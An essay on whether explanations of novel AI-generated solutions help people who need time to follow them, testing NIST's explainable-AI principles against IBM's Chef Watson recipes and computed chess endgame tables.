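# AI solutions that people did not think of, and whether explanations help when they take time to follow

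## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Much of it concerns judgements that a person could also have made, such as whether two photographs show the same face or whether a bank should grant a loan. The problem changes when a system finds a *novel solution*, an output that works and that experts in the field had neither reached nor expected. A novel solution can be a recipe, a game move, an experimental design or a proof. Experts then have no reasoning of their own to compare with the explanation, and they may need time to follow it.

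In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics and Facial Forensic Algorithms*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that AI systems can arrive at solutions outside people's usual lines of reasoning. Their example was Chef Watson, IBM's recipe generator. They added that such a system could possibly explain its reasoning, "but people will need time to understand and comprehend the explanation".

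Phillips and Przybocki claim little more than this. They cite no experiment on how long people need and do not say which people they mean. With the phrase "will need time", they also assume, without argument, that time is enough. These gaps matter because an explanation that a specialist can follow after a year of work is useless to someone who has to act this afternoon, though it may still be valuable to the specialist's field.

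### Why an explanation may clash with intuition

Phillips and Przybocki think that users accept an explanation when it fits their knowledge, background and intuition. They give four reasons why it may not fit. First, people are often wrong about how they make decisions. Rice and colleagues found that people do not know which facial features matter for recognising someone, so a correct account of those features can look mistaken. Second, a system may be better than people at the task, as algorithms are better than most people at comparing faces, and it may do so by analysing the evidence in ways that are new to them. Third, the solution may be novel, as Chef Watson illustrates. Fourth, the task may be too large for people, who can compare two face images but cannot work through the millions of samples in a national collection of mugshots and fingerprints.

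Time helps with some of these more than with others. A person can learn that she misunderstood her own face recognition. Time helps less with scale, because one examiner working without sleep would need almost four months to make a million comparisons at ten seconds each. With novelty, it could depend on the solution. Some strange solutions may rest on a short reason that anyone can learn once somebody has found it, but others may have no short reason.

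Phillips and Przybocki suggest the same remedy for all four situations. Perhaps only a specially trained group, with its own tools, will understand the system's rationale, and that group could then explain it to the public. They note that experts routinely do this with other complex systems. NIST's own later work gives some reason for doubt, though. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reviews how well people explain their conclusions to one another. It cites research on expert evidence in court, which found that most types of explanation that forensic scientists give to juries mislead them or invite confusion. If trained intermediaries explain fingerprints badly, they may not do better with reasoning they have only just learned to follow.

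### The four principles

The 2021 document is NISTIR 8312, NIST's final report on explainable AI. It grew out of four principles that Phillips and Przybocki had proposed for judging an explanation. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues released the principles for public comment in August 2020 in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, and a workshop in January 2021 continued the discussion, according to NIST's web page on explainability, *AI Research* (2020). The wording of the principles changed during this process.

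| Principle | Face-recognition paper, 2020 | Final report, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or a reason for every decision | The system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both |
| Interpretable (2020), Meaningful (2021) | Users understand the explanation and can complete their tasks with it | The intended readers understand the explanation |
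| Explanation accuracy | The explanation describes how the system came to its conclusion | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both |
| Knowledge limits | The system decides only under the conditions for which engineers designed and tested it | The system operates only under the conditions for which engineers designed it, and only with sufficient confidence in its output |

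The first principle requires only that an output come with some evidence or reasoning, which counts as an explanation even if it is false or unintelligible. Phillips and Przybocki note that when a bank identifies a customer by voice, a confidence score alone would be enough. So we learn little from hearing that a system "explained itself" unless we also know what the explanation contained and who could follow it.

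The second principle concerns the reader of the explanation. The August 2020 draft, excerpted in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems*, already used its new name, "Meaningful". Under both names, the principle was that different groups need different explanations of the same output. In a NIST news release, Phillips gave the example of an AI that helps to diagnose a disease, where the doctor may want the technical grounds for a treatment and the patient may want to know what it means for his life.

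Explanation accuracy requires an explanation to describe how the system came to its conclusion, whether the conclusion was right or wrong. This definition comes from the 2020 paper's fuller discussion, since the list at the head of the paper gives explanation accuracy almost the same wording as the interpretable principle, apparently by mistake. Phillips and Przybocki imagine a system that correctly labels an object on the road as a car. If the system explained that the object has two legs and three wings, the explanation would be obviously inaccurate. An explanation that the object is the right size and has four wheels would sound plausible, but it would also be inaccurate if the system had actually matched the object to a car in its training data.

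The second and third principles are in tension. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and differently again to her parents. The short version is easier to follow but leaves out nuances that a complete account would need. Similarly, cutting detail from an explanation of a novel solution can often reduce the time a reader needs, so an explanation may be quick to understand because it leaves something out.

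Robert Hoffman of the Institute for Human & Machine Cognition rejected the scheme in a short email on the day NIST released the draft. In *NIST Draft on Explainability*, Hoffman (2020) wrote that each of the four principles "is a myth" and that the literature review was conceptually out of date, but he gave no argument. Below his signature was a passage by Daniel Yankelovich against ignoring whatever one cannot easily measure. The time people need to understand something is a fair example of what such measurement can miss.

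### Time available and detail needed

How much explanation a person can use depends partly on how soon she has to act. Phillips and Przybocki show this on a chart they call a dance floor. The horizontal axis runs from situations that need an immediate response to those that allow long consideration, and the vertical axis runs from brief explanations to detailed ones. They place four people who might have to deal with a face-recognition match in the corners.

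A police officer at an active crime scene has to decide at once whether to bring a suspect in for questioning, and needs only a minimal reason for the system's match. A detective building a case has more time and wants enough to support an arrest. Jurors have little time but need a detailed explanation, in lay terms, of how the system performs in similar and dissimilar situations. A convict preparing her appeal has time and wants every detail of the match.

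A jury is in the uncomfortable position of needing a full explanation quickly, and a failure can put almost anyone in the same position. A customer who logs in to his bank by voice wants hardly any explanation while the system works, but if it locks him out, he wants a much fuller one just as quickly.

The chart's time axis shows how much time a person has. It doesn't show *comprehension time*, the time a given reader needs to understand the solution from its explanation. An explanation helps a decision only if comprehension time is shorter than the time available. This distinction may hardly matter for an ordinary face match, but with a novel solution, even an expert who has a free month may find that the explanation takes a year to follow.

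Other researchers had considered the user's time before NIST did. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, list the user's time and expertise among the factors that may determine what kind of explanation a task requires, and present both as hypotheses to test by experiment. A decision at a hospital bedside or in running a plant needs an explanation that people grasp quickly, whereas a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, named the same two factors and reported that none of the work they surveyed contained real experiments on the time required to understand an explanation.

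By 2021, Phillips and colleagues could list several studies that had timed people as they worked with explanations. Their final report has no counterpart to the earlier case study on AI superior to humans. The closest passage contrasts a tornado warning, which must be brief so that many people act fast, with an explanation used to debug a system, which may be long and full of technical language and may require time and effort from readers before they can decide what to do.

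### Verification, comprehension and explanation accuracy

Whether a solution is correct, why it works and how the system found it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. For example, a program given the number 8,051 might output 83 × 97, with the explanation that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and any difference of squares a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), which here is 83 × 97.

*Verification* means establishing that the answer is correct. Anyone who can multiply does it in a minute, without reading the reason.

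*Comprehension* means being able to say why the solution works and to use that reason on a new problem. A reader who has it can recognize 9,991 as 100² − 3² and factor it into 97 × 103. How long comprehension takes depends on the reader. Someone who remembers school algebra sees the factorization immediately, while someone who never learned any algebra needs a lesson first.

*Explanation accuracy* is whether the explanation describes what the program actually did. Suppose the program never used squares, and instead tried dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn until it found that 83 divides it exactly. The explanation would then be inaccurate, but the answer would still be correct, and the reader would still understand the algebra, which holds whatever the program did. She would be wrong about the program, and her mistake would show if she tried to predict which numbers slow it down.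 A complete log of the divisions would be accurate but wouldn't help her factor 9,991.

The example also shows that a good score on one standard test does not establish that an explanation is accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe experiments in which people receive an explanation and a new input and must predict the system's output. Someone who read the false explanation would correctly predict the output for 9,991, because a number has the same factors whatever method people use to find them.

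Verification alone is sometimes enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that an explanation is unnecessary when wrong results have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it, as with aircraft collision avoidance. They say people need explanations in science because their goal is knowledge, and a correct answer without a reason does not meet that goal.

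### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science faced a related difficulty with computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and, to some extent, on the person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to write down.

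Opacity in this sense can be temporary. A proof that is opaque to a student may become clear to her after months of study, and may never have been opaque to her teacher. Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion, which he did not distinguish in his 2004 book. He calls a process *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. When Phillips and Przybocki write that people will need time, they are in effect assuming the weaker kind of opacity.

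Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are of the stronger kind, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. The qualification "in practice" fits a little awkwardly with a definition based on impossibility. In a dispute with the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, he also allows that new mathematics could remove some of the opacity. If somebody found exact solutions to equations that scientists can currently only simulate, the link between the model and its application would become transparent. The old computation would still be unsurveyable, but people would have another way to reach the result that they could follow.

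That possibility matters a great deal for novel solutions, because Humphreys's definition is about processes and a solution is an output. A search that no human could retrace may end in a product of two small numbers or a half-page proof. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, makes a different objection, that the definition is too narrow. He grants that simulations contain too many computations for a person to follow, but thinks this is only part of what makes them opaque.

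The idea has since been applied to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind such a model's output in real time. The post expressly sets aside how far this reflects physical reality and how far it reflects costs and benefits. That distinction may not matter to someone who must decide now, but it determines whether a field that can spend decades on a result has any reason to try to understand it.

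### Four questions for each case

With these terms one can test the NIST claim against actual solutions, by asking the same things each time.

1. **What was new?** This requires some record of what experts knew and expected beforehand. A result that merely surprised the public does not qualify.
2. **What explanation existed?** The system may have supplied one, or people may have worked one out afterwards, and either may misdescribe how the system reached its output.
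3. **How long did it take to follow?** An answer needs a reader as well as a number, since a specialist's afternoon can be a beginner's year.
4. **What could people do meanwhile?** They may have been able to verify the solution, or to use it, long before anyone could say why it worked.

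## Chef Watson's recipes

Chef Watson was an IBM program that proposed unusual combinations of ingredients and drafted recipes for them. IBM named it after Watson, its system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and used it to argue that computers could do creative work. The only source Phillips and Przybocki cite for their example is a January 2016 post on IBM's own blog, which is thin support. The program's developers, the chefs who worked with it and several writers who cooked from its recipes have described it in more detail.

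### How the program chose ingredients

Varshney, Pinel and colleagues (2013), in *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity*, count a product as creative if a knowledgeable group judges it both new and valuable. A creative program has to produce many ideas and then pick out the good ones, and they thought earlier programs had failed at the second step. The art program AARON, for example, produced 150 pictures a night, but its creator looked through them all himself and chose five to print.

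Chef Watson used tens of thousands of existing recipes, which software broke down into ingredients, tools and steps. It took the typical ingredients of regional cuisines from Wikipedia, and the flavour compounds in each ingredient (the molecules that give it its smell and taste) from chemical databases. It also used ratings from laboratory experiments of how pleasant people found some of these compounds.

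A cook first chose a main ingredient, one or more cuisines and a type of dish, such as a Swiss-Thai quiche with asparagus. The program then swapped some ingredients in existing recipes and spliced parts of different recipes together, according to Empirical Zeal's *A New Kind of Food Science*, which draws on an interview with Varshney. This produced thousands or even millions of ingredient lists. The program scored each list for surprise, for pleasantness and for pairing, which depends on how many flavour compounds the ingredients share. The cook made the final choice, usually from the ten highest-ranked lists.

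To predict how pleasant an unrated compound would smell, the team fitted a linear regression (a formula that estimates one quantity from a weighted sum of others) to people's ratings of 70 compounds. Its inputs were properties of the molecule, such as the number of heavy atoms. The program then combined the estimates for all the compounds in a dish, assuming that the pleasantness of a mixture is roughly a weighted sum of the pleasantness of its parts. The evidence Varshney and colleagues cite for this assumption comes from mixtures of two compounds, but a single ingredient can contain hundreds. The score also covers only smell, not texture or temperature.

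For novelty they used *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how much a new recipe changes an observer's beliefs. Let A be the new recipe and let M range over the recipes that the observer already knows. Then

Bayesian surprise = Σ p(M | A) · log₂( p(M | A) / p(M) )

where p(M) is the probability that the observer gave to M before seeing A, and p(M | A) is the probability she gives it afterwards. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the later beliefs and the earlier ones. (The original formula has an integral in place of the sum and does not fix the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives an answer in bits.)

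For a small example, suppose that a cook sorts kebabs into two kinds, traditional and experimental, and expects nine in ten to be traditional. She then meets a kebab with strawberry and mushroom. She thinks that 1% of traditional kebabs would have this combination, and 9% of experimental ones. By Bayes' theorem she multiplies each prior belief by the matching percentage, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. The two products are equal, so she now gives each kind a probability of one half. The surprise is

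0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

She thinks onion is equally likely in both kinds of kebab, so a kebab with onion would not change her beliefs and would score zero. A cook who had expected nine in ten kebabs to be experimental would get only about 0.1 bits from the strawberry.

The score therefore depends on whose beliefs go into it. Chef Watson's came from a database of recipes, each treated as an unordered set of ingredients. A combination can be missing from a database without being new to experts, even just because an ingredient is spelled differently. In Cryptoforest's *Chef Watson* (2014), a beta tester of the web version describes asking for ingredients to go with broccoli. The program suggested black pepper as an ordinary match, and black peppercorns when he turned the setting up to maximum surprise.

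New recipes are also easy to generate. In *Flavor network and the principles of food pairing*, Ahn, Ahnert and colleagues (2011) estimate that about a million recipes are in use, out of more than a million billion possible ones. Almost any random list of ingredients would be new, so a recipe's value depends on whether it is good to eat.

### The strawberry and mushroom kebab

At the South by Southwest festival in Austin, IBM ran a food truck with Michael Laiskonis and James Briscione, two chefs from the Institute of Culinary Education in New York. For Laiskonis's Vietnamese apple kebab, the program also proposed strawberry and mushroom. In the institute's *Inside the #IBMFoodTruck*, he writes that he would never have thought to pair these two, and that the program determined they would go well together because they share a flavour compound, gamma-dodecalactone.

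Anyone can read that reason in a few seconds, including people who have never heard of gamma-dodecalactone. Finding out whether the kebab is any good takes a lot longer. The recipe in Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Made Me A Kebab* calls for pork meatballs that bake for 20 minutes, chicken that marinates for 30 minutes and then cooks for 10, and a pineapple broth that has to infuse for an hour. Even with several cooks at work, nobody could taste the finished dish in less than an hour. (A cook who shopped from the printed list of ingredients would also have come home without strawberries, which appear only in the instructions.)

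The magazine's reporter liked the kebab and found the fruit subtly sweet and surprisingly pleasant beside the pork. This is some evidence that the dish worked, but hardly evidence about pairing strawberry with mushroom, because the dish also contained curry powder, ginger, lime, vanilla, pineapple and two kinds of meat. Testing the stated reason would require serving the kebab with strawberry to some tasters and with a fruit that shares nothing with mushrooms to others, without telling them which was which.

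The kebab is a novel solution in a modest sense, since an experienced chef had not expected the combination and people enjoyed it. Briscione later used chicken, mushroom and strawberry again in a burger with strawberry "ketchup", according to The Forward's *Introducing Chicken And Mushroom Burgers With Strawberry “Ketchup”*. He could do that because people had liked the first dish, whether or not gamma-dodecalactone contributed to its appeal.

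### Is a shared compound a good reason?

Laiskonis's explanation is based on the *food-pairing hypothesis*, which says that ingredients are more likely to taste good together if they share flavour compounds. Some restaurants had used the hypothesis to find new combinations, such as white chocolate with caviar.

Ahn and colleagues checked whether 56,498 recipes from two American websites and one Korean one follow this rule. For each recipe, they counted the compounds shared by each pair of ingredients and averaged the counts. A mustard cream sauce made from chicken broth, mustard and cream scores zero because no two of its ingredients share a compound in their data, while a dish of apple, pork and cheddar scores 60. They compared each cuisine's average with that of random recipes in which each ingredient appeared as often as it does in the real cuisine.

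Ingredients in North American and Western European recipes shared more compounds than those in the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but ingredients in East Asian and Southern European recipes shared fewer. In East Asian cooking, the more compounds two ingredients shared, the less likely cooks were to use them together.

This is hard to reconcile with a general law of taste, unless many cuisines combine ingredients poorly. Even the Western result depends on a few foods. When Ahn and colleagues removed 13 ingredients from the North American data, including milk, butter, cocoa, vanilla, cream and egg, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Removing only five had the same result for East Asia. At least one of the 13 appears in about three quarters of the North American recipes, but a pattern that depends on butter and eggs gives little guidance on strawberries and mushrooms.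 The study also involved no tasting and measured only what people cook, which depends on habit and tradition as well as flavour.

The same data raise a more specific problem with the explanation for the kebab. Ahn and colleagues drew a network of 381 ingredients and connected any two that share at least one compound. On average, each ingredient was connected to about 214 of the other 380, or 56%. Two ingredients picked at random are therefore more likely than not to share a compound, so a shared compound isn't enough to distinguish a good pair from a bad one. When the researchers kept only the connections that were stronger than chance would explain, mushrooms were linked only to other mushrooms. Chef Watson's pairing score may well have used more information than the one compound that Laiskonis mentions. If so, the short explanation left out whatever made the pair stand out.

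The chef Heston Blumenthal, the hypothesis's best-known supporter, had done much to promote it but stopped supporting it before IBM's system appeared. He said in 2010 that one shared compound was "a slender justification for compatibility", The Spectator reports. Charles Spence, a psychology researcher at Oxford, thinks the experience of flavour is far more complex than any such simple approach allows, according to The Spectator Australia.

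*Food-bridging* (2017) extends the idea with a second principle, that two ingredients can go together if a chain of other ingredients connects them in the flavour network. This might help to describe cuisines that avoid pairing ingredients that share compounds. But it weakens the explanation of any particular dish, because the network is so dense that a chain connects almost any two foods. Someone who can use either principle can therefore justify nearly every recipe.

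### What cooks and reviewers found

The most enthusiastic reports come from people who worked with IBM. Laiskonis told Popular Science that the program had already changed his approach to creativity. Varshney and colleagues write that a Caymanian plantain dessert from the system scored higher for creativity than existing recipes from online collections. They do not say how many judges took part or how much higher it scored. A dish could also score well on creativity mostly because it is odd.

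In April 2015, IBM and the Institute of Culinary Education published a cookbook with more than 65 of the recipes. Hackett (2015) reports mixed reviews in *This computer designs really bizarre food recipes*: one reviewer called the results "confoundingly cohesive" and another called them "algorithmically lousy". In *Cognitive Cooking with Chef Watson*, British Food in America's reviewer thought most of the innovation was "more apparent than real". He considered the Indian paella a misnamed pilau and the tomato and mozzarella tart a pizza on the wrong dough. He also pointed out that the chefs, who had spent hundreds of hours on testing, supplied all the technique. This limits how much the program can be credited with a solution, because it contributed a list of ingredients that a chef then turned into something edible.

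Home cooks had less help. They used a web version that IBM had built with the magazine *Bon Appétit* from nearly 10,000 of its recipes. CNNMoney (2015) reported that it had a slider from "keep it classic" to "surprise me". In How We Get To Next's *I Let IBM’s Robot Chef Tell Me What to Cook*, a food writer with years of kitchen experience cooked from it for five days. He fully expected to throw away a pizza with cod, radishes, ginger and olives, but he ate two pizzas. An experienced cook had misjudged the recipe from reading it, which is a good reason to insist on tasting.

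His complaints were mostly about the method. The program had adapted a blood sausage porridge from a recipe for rye porridge with morels. It replaced the rye with rice but kept the rye's long cooking time, and the recipe called for eight cups of stock to one and a half cups of rice. Other recipes left out how long to bake a crust or how to know that the fish was done. A writer for MIT Technology Review had to look up how long to poach a pear and puzzled over an instruction to use 1¼ heads of lettuce, though his family enjoyed the salad.

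These faults plausibly have the same cause. According to the workshop abstract *Chef Watson*, the system inferred the steps for a new dish from existing records. It could therefore combine ingredients that nobody had combined before, but it had to borrow the instructions from dishes that people already made, and steps that work for one ingredient, such as rye, may not work for another, such as rice.

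The reporter for The Washington Post's *Meet Chef Watson, IBM's futuristic foodie robot* (2015) baked corn tarts in a strawberry-jam glaze and learned that corn and strawberries both contain a lot of the compound furaneol. She thought this was why the combination was almost okay. But the tarts were also sticky and mottled, and she wondered why the program had not proposed a corn panna cotta with strawberry sauce. Even if the shared compound helped the combination, it did not explain the choice of texture.

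It isn't certain that the web version relied on such chemistry. The Cryptoforest blogger checked the suggestions for broccoli against shared aroma compounds and found no match. He guessed that the program simply counted how often ingredients occur together in recipes. IBM's *Lancez vous dans la cuisine cognitive avec le ChefWatson* (2015), the press release that announced the app's opening to everyone that June, lists food chemistry among the things the program had learned, and his check of one vegetable does not refute that. Still, a home cook who explained her tarts by their furaneol might have been describing a calculation the program never made.

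The app was still running in spring 2018, when Lafayette Magazine's *Planning to hire a chef to create a meal plan* warned readers about the rutabaga burger. IBM had never intended recipes to be its main business. Steve Abrams, an engineer on the project, told The Washington Post that the company had created Chef Watson only as "a metaphor" for the creative work its computers could do elsewhere.

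### Explaining a recipe after the fact

By 2020, Varshney had moved to the software company Salesforce and was working on how to explain the output of programs like Chef Watson. In *Explaining Creative Artifacts*, Varshney, Rajani and Socher (2020) propose explaining a finished recipe as a chain of steps, each from one idea to a related one. They base this on the psychological finding that people think largely by association.

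The method begins with a network of ingredients, in which the link between two ingredients is shorter the more flavour compounds they share. It then searches for the shortest route that visits every ingredient in the recipe exactly once. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest trip through a set of towns.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thyme and clove share eight compounds, clove and lavender share five, and thyme and lavender share two. Let the length of each connection be one divided by the number of shared compounds. The route thyme–clove–lavender then has a length of 1/8 + 1/5 = 0.325, compared with 0.625 for clove–thyme–lavender and 0.7 for thyme–lavender–clove. The explanation given to the cook would therefore follow the first route: thyme goes with clove because they share eight compounds, and clove goes with lavender because they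 share five. In the paper's own example, a spice mixture for pastries, one link is between lavender flower and clove, which share methyl benzoate, carvone and linalyl acetate.

Such a chain does not meet NIST's test of explanation accuracy, and its inventors do not claim that it does. They want a human-like process that could have produced the recipe, even if the real algorithm was different, and they call the system's inner workings irrelevant to this purpose. For Chef Watson, the chain would be partly accurate, because the pairing score also counted shared compounds, but it would leave out surprise and pleasantness, which also counted.

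Another weakness of the chain is that the method produces one for every recipe. If two ingredients aren't directly connected, it links them through ingredients that aren't in the dish. A random list of ingredients would therefore get an explanation in the same confident form as a list a chef had spent a week perfecting, and only the total cost of the route would differ. Varshney, Rajani and Socher propose this cost as a measure of novelty, since distant ideas are harder to connect, and suggest that it could also show how implausible an explanation is.

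That proposal is the closest thing in this literature to a prediction about comprehension time. If larger leaps are harder to follow, people should take longer to understand a recipe reached by larger leaps than one reached by smaller leaps. Researchers could test this by timing people, but the 2020 paper leaves tests on people for later.

The explanations in IBM's original interface had been more accurate. At the bottom of the screen, the professional version displayed the scores for surprise, pleasantness and pairing that the program had actually used, so that cooks would understand the ranking and trust it. Phillips and Przybocki wrote that such a system could possibly explain its reasoning, but by then Chef Watson had been doing so, at least in outline, for several years. A cook could read the scores about as quickly as the remark about gamma-dodecalactone, but she learned equally little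 from either about why the food would taste good.

### What people needed time for

People needed seconds to read the explanation for the kebab and more than an hour to verify the dish. The time needed to understand why it works is harder to estimate, because the food-pairing hypothesis is too weak to explain why strawberry suits mushroom or predict which other pairs would work. Even after a month of studying flavour chemistry, a cook would still have to taste a pairing to judge it.

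Laiskonis came to understand something about the program. For a burrito, he chose chocolate as the main ingredient because it contains dozens or even hundreds of flavour compounds, which would give the system plenty to match. By the time of the festival, he had worked with it for about two years. His experience could support NIST's claim, since an expert spent a long time with an unfamiliar system and learned to steer it, but nobody measured how much of that time he needed, and what he learned was how to get interesting lists out of the program. Briscione compared the experience to a puzzle in which you know that the ingredients will work together but not how or in what form.

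Chef Watson is therefore a poor example for the claim that people need time to understand an explanation, though the claim might hold for a better recipe program. Ahn and colleagues note that a proper account of flavour should include each compound's concentration and the smallest amount that people can detect, and that they lacked the data for either. An explanation that covered these for a dozen ingredients, and what cooking does to them, could run to many pages. A chef might need weeks to follow it, but she might then be able to predict how a dish would taste before she cooked it.

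## Perfect chess endgame tables and what experts could learn from them

When only a few pieces are left on a chess board, a computer can find and prove the best move in every possible position. An *endgame table* stores the results. Its moves are always correct, but the table doesn't include the reasons for them, so a player who wants to know why a move is best has to work it out herself.

### Building a table backwards from checkmate

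By 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed a complete table for king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen (White, say) can force a win from all but a few special starting positions. Building such a table takes no judgement about chess, only the rules:

1. The program generates every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks each position in which Black is checkmated and gives it a distance of 0.
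3. It finds each position in which White can move to a marked one. The distance is one more than the smallest distance White can reach.
4. It finds each position in which Black has legal moves but all of them lead to marked positions. The distance is the largest that Black can reach.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new. White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

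Suppose it is White's turn and White has three moves, after which Black can hold out for 12, 9 or 15 more moves. White should choose the second, and the position has a distance of 10. On Black's turn the preference is reversed. If Black's replies leave White needing 4, 7 or 9 moves, Black chooses the last, and the distance is 9. (When White captures the rook, the game passes into the simpler ending of king and queen against king, which the programmer has to solve first.)

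Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 = 15,249,024 ways. Without pawns, a board can be rotated or reflected into eight equivalent forms, which leaves about 1.9 million arrangements. Either side may be to move, which doubles the count to about 3.8 million, including some illegal cases. This probably explains why ChessBase, a chess software company, counts 1.9 million positions in the table, while van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, give about 4 million entries. They also mention earlier work on the same idea, Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis.

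A computer can easily verify the table, because a second program can check every entry against the entries one move away. The only explanation the table provides is the distance. This explanation fully meets NIST's standard of explanation accuracy, because the program picks a move by comparing distances. But a player who is told that one move wins in 23 and another in 26 has not learned what is wrong with the second.

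### How masters fared

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, the organisers invited two International Masters to show how to win with the queen while Thompson's table chose the moves for the rook. They were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Neither could win, despite many attempts. Van Emden and Vellino quote an account of the event by Donald Michie, a British artificial intelligence researcher, who adds that the masters wanted to ask what ideas lay behind the defence, but neither the program nor its author could explain them.

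Players had long known that the queen should win, and a master could normally count on beating any human defender, but they had not known how well the side with the rook could defend. Rubery, in the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*, says the ending seems easy in tournaments mostly because defenders do not know how to make it difficult. The table's defence was a new solution, and experts could see every move of it but could not say why it worked.

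The grandmaster Walter Browne played the same ending in 1978 against Belle, a chess program from Bell Laboratories that used the table. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This ending has no pawns, so Browne had 50 moves to win the rook or give mate. *Browne v Belle*, by DavidMMIX, reports that the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded that he would not manage it. He prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50 of that game, Rubery reports.

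Browne's rematch is the best evidence in this episode that time helps. He first failed against a defence that no human had taught him to expect, then beat it after some study. But he won with no moves to spare, so he had hardly mastered the ending, and two games by one player are weak evidence of how long others would need.

He may also have learned something fairly compact. The last 16 moves of his win repeat one kind of *zugzwang*, a position in which a player would be safe if he could pass but has to move and so weakens his defence. DavidMMIX recommends remembering the tactic for this ending. Knowing it gives a player a reason that applies to many positions, which she could not get from reading the entries for those positions one at a time.

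Even with the table available to study, most grandmasters still cannot win this ending against the computer's perfect defence, according to ChessBase, though some have practised the defending side. At the 2001 world championship in Moscow, Boris Gelfand reached the ending with the rook against Peter Svidler. Most players would have resigned, but Gelfand played on. He defended almost flawlessly until move 85, when he allowed a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) that would have won his rook. Svidler missed it. A player can evidently learn much of the table's defence by practice, and an opponent can still find that defence hard to beat more than twenty years after Thompson computed the table.

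### Memory, calculation and the human window

Michie thought that a program could be correct and still take a form that people could not use. He called the forms people can use the *human window*. Van Emden and Vellino explain this idea by comparing programs that play the same endgame perfectly but divide the work differently between memory and calculation.

The table is at one extreme because it needs a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. The program only looks up the position. A person could do the same with a printed copy, although at 400 entries a page Thompson's table would fill 10,000 pages. Michie objected that each entry gives a move without showing how it helps towards checkmate. The move may even look wrong to a master. He called such a program human-executable but not human-intelligible.

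Pure search is the other extreme. Such a program contains little more than the rules of chess and the principle that whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. It looks ahead through every move and reply to the end of the game. The program is human-intelligible, because anyone who plays chess can understand and check it, but it is not human-executable, because people can hold only a few layers of moves in short-term memory. The human window is the range between the two extremes where a program is both human-intelligible and human-executable.

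van Emden and Vellino describe two ways to get there. One starts from the table, groups together positions that call for the same move, and replaces each group with a rule for recognising it. The other starts from search and divides the ending into stages with goals of their own, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

Stages greatly reduce the amount of calculation. Suppose each player always has ten moves to choose from. Looking 12 turns ahead then means considering 10¹², or a trillion, sequences. If a player can instead aim for an intermediate goal every four turns, she needs only three searches of 10⁴ sequences each, or 30,000 in total. That is still too many for a person, but she can also use the goals to decide which moves are worth considering. This only works if somebody knows what the goals are.

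The size of the table varies greatly with the ending. A table for king and pawn against king, which van Emden and Vellino credit to Clarke in 1977, has 98,304 entries. For the whole of chess they use an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal positions. At ten bytes each, these would take 10⁵¹ bytes, far more than any computer can store. A pure search program for the whole game needs only about 10⁴ bytes of code, but it would never finish. Programs that play the full game well therefore have to compromise between storage and search, and a compromise that suits a computer may not suit a person.

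Van Emden and Vellino argue that cost would push programmers towards the human window in an idealised market, where buyers can trade memory against processing speed at any price, because the cheapest computer able to play the ending would run one of the intermediate programs. They concede that this argument has no practical force for queen against rook, since even the cheapest real computer can hold the whole table. There is therefore little commercial reason to look for the ideas behind the table.

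Michie's concern extended beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to step in if it malfunctioned. The operators could not make sense of the mill's behaviour. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was running the mill better than they could have. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. They needed to understand how the computer controlled the mill, because their job was to recognise when it went wrong.

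### Could a correct strategy have no usable explanation?

Michie (1985) compared large stores of answers to writing, which Socrates criticized because a reader who asks what a text means gets only the same words back. An endgame table fits this comparison well, since it gives a player the same move however often she consults it. Michie expected such stores to survive and be useful, as writing has been, but he called them a mixed blessing.

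In a 1989 lecture, Michie went further and argued that "machine strategies [are] not necessarily explainable" (Michie, 1989). He connected the obscurity of computer chess with limits on the theories people can construct and the solutions they can grasp, and he extended the argument to the problem of predicting proteins in molecular biology. If he is right, some strategies lie outside the human window in every form, and the NIST assumption that people only need time is wrong for those strategies.

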